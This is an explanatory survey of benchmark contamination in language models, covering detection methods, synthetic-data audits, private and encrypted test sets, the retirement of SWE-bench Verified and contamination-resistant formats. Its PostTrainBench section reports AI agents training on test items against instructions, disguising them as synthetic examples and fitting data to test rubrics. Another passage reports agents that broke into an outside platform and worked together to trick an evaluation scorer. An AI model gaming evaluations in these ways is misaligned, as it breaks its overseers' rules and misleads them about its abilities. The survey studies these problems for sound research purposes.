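*Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (Mehta, 2026) combines four checks. The first measures whether a model assigns high probability to even the least predictable words of a test question, which suggests that the question was in its training data. The second looks for training texts whose embeddings cluster around test items. The third compares the steps of worked solutions, and the fourth measures how far a model's accuracy falls on paraphrased test questions.

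Mehta made four kinds of contaminated data from 450 questions in MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The first kind contained exact copies of the questions, and the second contained paraphrases by GPT-4. The third contained new items that a model wrote on the same topics, such as similar types of maths problem. The fourth contained items that the model wrote to imitate the benchmark's style of reasoning from examples. Three machine-learning researchers decided which items counted as contaminated.

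The results are F1 scores, which combine precision P, the share of flagged items that are contaminated, with recall R, the share of contaminated items that the method flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| F1 score | 13-word matching | Best earlier method | Four-level detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copies | 0.925 | 0.945 | 0.960 |
| Paraphrases | 0.400 | 0.810 | 0.875 |
| New items on the same topics | 0.165 | 0.550 | 0.755 |
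| Imitated reasoning | 0.210 | 0.310 | 0.650 |

The paper's summary gives scores of 0.17 to 0.49 for earlier methods on the third kind, compared with 0.76 for the new detector. That range omits an earlier method that combines an embedding search with GPT-4's judgement and scored 0.55, so the improvement over the best earlier method is about 0.21, not 0.27.

The larger problem is that the third kind includes new maths problems of a familiar type, which most teachers would call practice. The detector's score therefore partly measures agreement with three people about which texts are practice and which are duplicates. Real training data also contain far fewer duplicates than these test cases. If four in every 10,000 texts were duplicates, a detector that wrongly flagged 5 percent of the other texts would raise about 125 false alarms for every duplicate it found.

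Outsiders can use the fourth check, paraphrasing the test, without access to the training data. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tried this on 100 MMLU questions with six models, all out of date by December 2026. Average accuracy fell from 61.5 percent on the original wording to 56.4 percent on the paraphrases. This is weak evidence of contamination. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and scored 8.9 points higher on them than on the originals, while DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.2 percent on the originals, which suggests a fault in the test setup. Paraphrases less clear than the originals would also lower scores.

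### An audit of rewritten web pages

There is also evidence that generating data needn't add copied test questions. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, had small models rewrite web pages as maths problems, lists of questions and answers, tables and tutorials. They flagged any document that shared ten consecutive words with an item from their 12 benchmarks. The worst combination of model and format had 5,991 flagged documents out of about 10.5 million, or 0.057 percent. On average, the rewritten text had 735 flagged documents per billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 841 in the web pages it came from.

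The audit makes large-scale copying unlikely. If the generators had been reproducing benchmark questions from memory, the rate should have been higher in their output than in the source. But the fall from 841 to 735 doesn't show that rewriting removed any test content, because rewriting breaks up runs of ten words even when it keeps the meaning. If one of the web pages had contained the kettle question, the audit would have flagged that page but missed the reworded version about an urn.

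Even a small percentage can amount to many documents. The finished dataset, FinePhrase, has 486 billion tokens. The model that wrote it had a measured rate of 651 flagged documents per billion tokens, and at that rate FinePhrase would contain about 316,000 flagged documents, though some of these matches will be common phrases. The result also doesn't hold for every synthetic dataset. REWIRE, an earlier collection of rewritten web text, had about 1,900 flagged documents per billion tokens.

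### When agents write the training data

The duplicates in Olmo 3's data were probably accidental. But in *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) observed AI agents putting test material into training data after being told not to. Each agent received one of four small base models, one of seven target benchmarks, internet access and ten hours on one processor to raise the model's score as far as it could. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2 percent, up from 7.5 percent before training. A later version of *PostTrainBench* gives 27.9 percent for the best agent.

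The instructions prohibited training on the test's questions or answers, but an audit of the newer agents raised 23 contamination flags across five of them. Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs, eight of them involving HumanEval, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

Some agents loaded the test and trained on it. MiniMax M2.5 repeated all 448 questions of a GPQA test set ten times in its training data. Other agents wrote test questions into their own scripts as "synthetic" examples. Kimi K2.5 described one such set as "exactly like HumanEval format", and Opus 4.6 once added "_custom" to the function names but left the tasks and solutions unchanged. Opus 4.6 also used a public dataset that contained problems derived from HumanEval.

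In the subtlest cases, the agents copied no questions. Opus 4.6 looked up which items its model had failed in BFCL, a test of calling software functions correctly, and generated training data for those failures. Kimi K2.5 extracted themes and grading criteria from HealthBench, a test of health advice that an LLM judge scores against rubrics, and wrote training data to fit them. Word matching would probably catch the renamed functions, because their descriptions were identical, but in these two cases there are no copied questions for it to find.

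The auditor was an LLM agent based on GPT-5.1 Codex, which read the code from each run. Runs it flagged received the untrained model's score. Its instructions were not entirely consistent, since they listed unclear cases as prohibited but also told it to report no contamination if the arguments against contamination outweighed those for it. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the auditor may have missed violations or flagged runs that broke no rules, so the count of 23 depends on one model's judgment.

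They also suggest that more capable agents break the rules more often, since Opus 4.6 had both the best score and the most flags. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-best score, 21.6 percent, and no flags. Some cases may not have been deliberate. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on BFCL's test data, which the site hosting it labels "train". As of December 2026, all these agents are older models, and their rates may not apply to current ones.

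### Where practice ends

The kettle question could become an exercise about an urn with the same quantities, then one with different quantities, then one about filling lorries with crates, and finally general practice in division. There is no obvious point at which this stops being contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues count an exercise as a duplicate if it teaches everything needed for the test question, even if whoever wrote it had never seen the test. One MBPP task is to flatten a nested list. Programmers do this all the time, and it would be odd to say that every tutorial on it leaks the benchmark.

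The alternative is to ask whether the test helped produce the training data. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) applies a strict version of this rule, barring its agents from including test questions, answers, rubrics or transformations of them in the training data or in the prompts used to generate it. This would clearly rule out Kimi K2.5's use of the HealthBench rubrics. PostTrainBench's auditor, by contrast, had instructions to let agents view test questions as long as they didn't train on them, so it is unclear whether agents could train on data written after studying the failures.

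The strict rule does not stop a test from leaking through its scores. *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out that this can happen when developers query the same evaluation repeatedly. PostTrainBench's agents could run the evaluation as often as they liked, and choosing the training method that scores best adapts a model to the test without copying anything from it.

Rules are better based on where training data came from, because developers can record that. But knowing the origin doesn't settle how to interpret a score, since practice on questions that don't derive from the test can also raise the score more than the ability it is meant to measure. Niklaus and colleagues therefore distinguish better training data from data that only resembles the benchmark's format. Training on their tables with questions raised one reading-comprehension score by 18.7 points over ordinary web text, but lowered the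 score on HellaSwag. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting results on a related control benchmark where the model scores well above chance.

How much this matters depends on how the score is used. One PostTrainBench agent trained Gemma 3 4B to score 89 percent on BFCL, compared with 67 percent for Google's general-purpose version. Someone who only needs function calls may reasonably prefer the specialised model, but its higher score doesn't mean it is a better assistant. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that developers may want to train on every common task, and ask only that they disclose it.

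None of these studies looked for reworded items from benchmarks of LLM judges or recommenders. Searching the training data for matching questions would not be enough for those benchmarks. It is legitimate to teach a recommender to discount unsupported endorsements, but the training data could also teach it BiasRecBench's rule that the endorsed option is always wrong, even if every shopping request is new.

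## What keeps test items hard to game

To keep a test useful once models have trained on similar material, benchmark builders can prune exploitable questions, grade free answers against a reference, or place cues on the correct option as well as on distractors, so that the items reveal less about the answer. More often, they control who can see the items and how long the items stay in use. If these measures work, tests that use them should distinguish the best models for longer.

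### How 60 benchmarks wore out

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for such a difference in 60 text-based benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models score close to the test's ceiling and nobody can reliably tell them apart. They call it stagnation when the top models are indistinguishable but still far from the ceiling.

Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce. For a test of n items, with the two scores s₁ and s₅ written as fractions:

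SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap (how much it typically varies by chance), and R is the gap measured in standard errors. The index is 1 when the five models tie and approaches 0 as they spread out. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2 and 99.2 percent. That gap is 0.30 standard errors, which gives an index of 0.92.

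By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with an index of 0.7 or more. The usual protections made no clear difference. The 14 benchmarks with templated questions did not differ significantly from the other 46 (p = 0.10), and the four with private test sets were no less saturated than the 56 public ones. When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together, age and test size had the most consistent effects. Benchmarks written by experts were also less saturated than others of similar age.

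The count of 29 depends heavily on the formula's standard error, which divides by √n instead of the usual n. MATH-500 therefore counts as if it had about 22 questions. The researchers chose √n to stop a few very large tests from dominating the results. The last column below shows the index recalculated with the full number of items.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Published index | Index with ordinary standard error |
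| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

When the researchers tested this change, the benchmarks' ranking stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. Comparisons between kinds of benchmark are therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

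The effect of test size is partly true by definition, since a larger test lowers the index even when the scores stay the same. The evidence on age is also modest. The share of saturated benchmarks was 42.9 percent among those less than two years old and 54.5 percent among those more than five years old, but the trend was not significant before the researchers adjusted for other properties.

### Why saturation does not settle the question

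Four private benchmarks are far too few to show that privacy doesn't help. If two of the four were saturated, the true rate for private tests could be anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent. The comparison of templated benchmarks, with groups of 14 and 46, is only a little better. The saturation rates would have to differ by roughly 43 percentage points for a study to detect the difference four times out of five.

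The data are also observational, so groups that differ in templating or privacy may differ in subject, difficulty and the care that went into them. "Templated" here means repeated question wording, not a cue that always appears on a wrong option.

Even a perfect comparison would not show why a benchmark is saturated. Models will all score near the top if they have mastered the subject or if they have all learned the same shortcut. A shortcut that only some models have learned spreads the scores out, which would make the benchmark look healthy on a saturation index. Even a gap like Qwen3-VL-32B's lead over Gemini 3 Pro on VSI-Bench's counting questions would have this effect, though that lead reversed once the questions were rebuilt.

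### Private test sets

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five ways that information about the answers can reach a model. Separating them helps show which ones a safeguard protects against.

| Route | What reaches the model | What can close it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | The test item, in any wording | Keeping items private, filtering training data |
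| Derivative | The source from which someone wrote the item | Items that combine several sources |
| Temporal | News of the event that settled the answer | Questions still open when training ended |
| Distributional | The pattern that the items share | Changing the items without changing the skill they test |
| Acquired | The answer itself, during the test | Isolating the model and reading the record of what it did |

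Keeping a test set private prevents developers from training models on its items, but not on similar ones. Even if Tang and colleagues had kept all of BiasRecBench's items secret, a developer could have read how they built them and trained a model on items built the same way. The model could then have learned the benchmark's rule that the endorsed option is wrong.

ARC-AGI is a well-guarded test that may have leaked. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second version has 400 public training puzzles, 120 fully private ones and 120 "semi-private" ones. The semi-private puzzles could leak because testing commercial models means sending them the puzzles. Every puzzle follows a different rule, which was meant to make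 preparation impossible.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which presents the benchmark's third version, argues that models have overfitted to the first two. If the public and private puzzles are similar enough, a developer can generate huge numbers of puzzles like the public ones and cover most of what the private set could contain. As evidence, the paper quotes reasoning in which Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's own color numbering, calling green 3 and magenta 6, although the prompt had mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmark. This is good evidence that ARC-AGI material was in the training data, but it doesn't show how many points the model gained from it. The paper concludes that private items must differ in kind from any public example.

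Keeping test items secret also prevents outsiders from inspecting them for faults, and it gives developers without a budget for official testing fewer chances to take part.

### Marker strings and encrypted answers

Public tests need some other way to stay out of training data. Benchmark builders can put a long random code, usually called a canary string, in every file. Developers can then delete any document containing the code before training. Adding it takes almost no effort, but it works only if developers filter for the code and people who copy the questions also copy the code.

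In 2022, BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced canary strings, unique codes that mark test files so that developers can filter them out of training data. *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in late 2025, can reproduce BIG-bench's code, as several earlier models could. Some documents containing the code must therefore have got through the filtering. These may have been articles about the code rather than test questions, so the finding doesn't show that the models' scores are inflated.

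Google chooses to search for the text of benchmark questions instead of filtering by marker. This is the weaker method according to the post, but a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini disagrees, because it also catches copies that have lost their marker. Each filter can catch documents that the other misses, and both sides would prefer to use both.

Failing to remove even one copy of a test from the training data can matter, at least in small models. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained models of up to 344 million parameters on web text that included varying numbers of copies of the MATH test. A single copy lowered prediction error below the estimated minimum that any amount of training on clean text could reach. Further training on fresh text reduced the effect.

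Encrypting the answers, or the whole test, keeps readable copies out of web crawls without relying on developers to filter their training data. But evaluators need the key, and builders often publish it with the encrypted file. An agent that can browse the web and run code could also use the key to decrypt the file.

Encryption also has no effect on plain-text copies elsewhere, such as the medical exam questions that circulate on revision websites and forums. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web while answering medical questions. On the older MedMCQA benchmark, Tongyi DeepResearch opened pages that revealed the answer for about 24 percent of questions, compared with 1 percent on the newer MedXpertQA.

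When the agent found the answer, it usually responded correctly. On MedMCQA, it was right 97.5 percent of the time when it had found the answer but not a separate copy of the question, and 84.4 percent when its search had turned up only links to likely sources of the benchmark. The questions with leaked answers may have been easier, so leakage may not explain the whole difference. Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage inflated scores by up to 4 percent. The largest effect was on a set of 149 questions, where 4 percent is at most six questions.

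Cutting off internet access blocks this kind of search, as long as the isolation holds. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research found that agents that had broken into an outside platform had spent days working together to trick their evaluation's scorer into accepting cheats (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

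### Replacing old questions with new ones

Some benchmarks regularly replace old questions with new ones so that models can't have memorised the answers. This protection is temporary, because the new questions enter training data soon after release. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which itself relies on newly published text, points out that a recent date doesn't guarantee that a model hasn't seen the material before. A new exam question may repeat an old one, and a new article may quote text that has been online for years.

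LiveBench and LiveCodeBench both add new questions, yet their published saturation indices are 0.99 and 0.77. LiveBench's top models scored only about 79 percent, so by Akhtar and colleagues' own definition this looks more like stagnation than saturation. The new questions may well have kept memorised answers out, but they did not make the test better at separating the best models, which would take more questions or harder ones.

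Replacing test questions also makes progress harder to track. If a model scores 70 percent in March and its successor scores 74 percent on different questions in September, the September questions may have been easier. Giving both models the same questions would solve this, but the newer model may have trained on the March set.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was one of the most widely used tests of programming ability, but careful checking before its release did not keep it reliable. Each item gives a model a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check whether the model's code change fixes the problem. Before releasing the benchmark in August 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500.

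In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI said that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real programming. It stopped reporting the scores and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The first of OpenAI's two reasons was faulty grading. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16 percent of the benchmark. Some tests required a particular function name that was not in the problem report, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. If no model could solve any of the faulty problems without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84 percent. The best published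 score had already reached 80.9 percent.

The second reason was memorisation. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts. Each of the three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem in some cases. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem from only its identification number. GPT-5 knew the solutions and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks and then reviewed its published examples by hand. The examples show that memorisation happened, but not how much it affected any model's score.

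The two faults make each other worse, because when a test rejects correct solutions, a model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage over one that can only program well. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem report did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter.

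OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because the same questioning had revealed fewer and milder signs of memorisation there. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated review with human supervision put the figure at 27.4 percent, and engineers at 34.1 percent.

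The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. The 80.3 percent score is higher than the share of sound tasks, so models must have passed some broken ones. Weak tests may have accepted some incomplete fixes. Some models had also found the answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

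### New values and new wording

Refilling a template with new values takes much less work than writing new questions. A model that has memorised "six" as the answer to a question about filling cups from a 1.7-litre kettle gains nothing if the kettle now holds 1.9 litres. The best-known example of this method is GSM-Symbolic, from 2024, which turned school maths problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. Models that had done well on such problems often failed when the names or numbers changed, or when the question included an irrelevant clause.

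Angulo and colleagues recommend checking any benchmark by altering its items. Before testing, the evaluator chooses changes that should not affect the skill being measured, then reports scores on the original and altered items. A drop larger than chance would explain suggests that the model relied on the familiar version. Few evaluators do this. Angulo and colleagues audited 41 model reports and evaluation papers and found that fewer than a quarter in any group reported on whether their items could be regenerated. The exact share is uncertain because the two people classifying the documents often disagreed.

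Filling a template with new values doesn't make items harder to game when the template itself contains the clue, as with VSI-Bench's predictable answers or BiasRecBench's endorsements. Generating more items this way would only give a model more practice at using that clue.

Varied wording has the same limit. It defeats a search for fixed phrases and makes a memorised sentence less useful. But training on reworded items can still raise scores on unseen items from the same benchmark, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with their murder mysteries. The relation between the clue and the answer has to vary, for example in which option receives the endorsement.

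### Questions that a model can read but not train on

In May 2026, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, proposed publishing tests in a form that models can answer but can't learn from. Let D be the test in plain text, φ a method of converting it, and M a model with parameters θ. The converted test φ(D) is contamination-resistant for M if it meets two conditions:

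- M(φ(D)) gives valid results on the task.
- Training steps on φ(D), written ∇θ L(Mθ, φ(D)) for a loss function L, do not improve the model's general performance.

The proposal adds three requirements. Irreversibility means that recovering the original test D from the converted test φ(D) is too difficult or expensive to be worthwhile. Equivalence means that the model M responds to the converted test much as it would to the original, so that M(φ(D)) ≈ M(D). Interoperability means that the converted test can be translated for other models.

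The method relies on a difference between training and answering in Transformers, the design behind most LLMs. As a Transformer reads a question, each layer stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token. To write an answer, the model needs these stored lists and the last token's activations from just before the final layer, but no longer needs the words of the question. Ordinary training does need the words. The builders would therefore publish

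({K, V} for every layer, h, Y)

where K and V are the keys and values, h is the last token's activations and Y is the right answer in plain text. They would produce these numbers with one widely used "anchor" model, and evaluators would translate them for the model they want to test.

Storage is the most obvious drawback. For Llama 2 7B, 100,000 tokens of questions take up 50 gigabytes, compared with less than half a megabyte as plain text. Al-Lawati and colleagues give a figure of 350 megabytes after compression, but that keeps only 0.7 percent of the stored numbers, which slightly affects performance. Keeping 12 percent, which maintains performance, would take about 6 gigabytes.

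Translation adds to the cost of testing and could also distort scores. Errors could build up as a model writes a long answer, and they would probably be larger for models that differ more from the anchor. A low score might then reflect a poor translation. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest comparing results on converted and original versions of existing benchmarks, but they argue mainly from earlier work on translating between models, not from a trial of the complete system. The method also doesn't apply to models with other designs, and it is poorly suited to conversations and agent tasks because the input changes during the test.

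It is doubtful whether the converted questions would stay secret. The proposal cites attacks that recover text from stored keys and values. These attacks work best on models with an older form of attention (the mechanism that uses the keys and values), such as Llama 2 7B. Anyone who can run the model on a converted question may have an easier method, which is to add an instruction to repeat the question. A capable model might do so.

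The second condition is also weaker than it sounds, because it covers only standard training methods. A developer who wanted to cheat could keep the published numbers fixed and train the model to produce the published answers from them. The proposal is therefore more convincing as protection against accidental contamination, where a web crawl picks up a test.

The conversion could make shortcuts in judge and recommender benchmarks harder to find. Readers could no longer inspect the questions, so they might not notice that the endorsed option is always wrong. The model being tested would still receive that information, because an equivalent item must work like the original.
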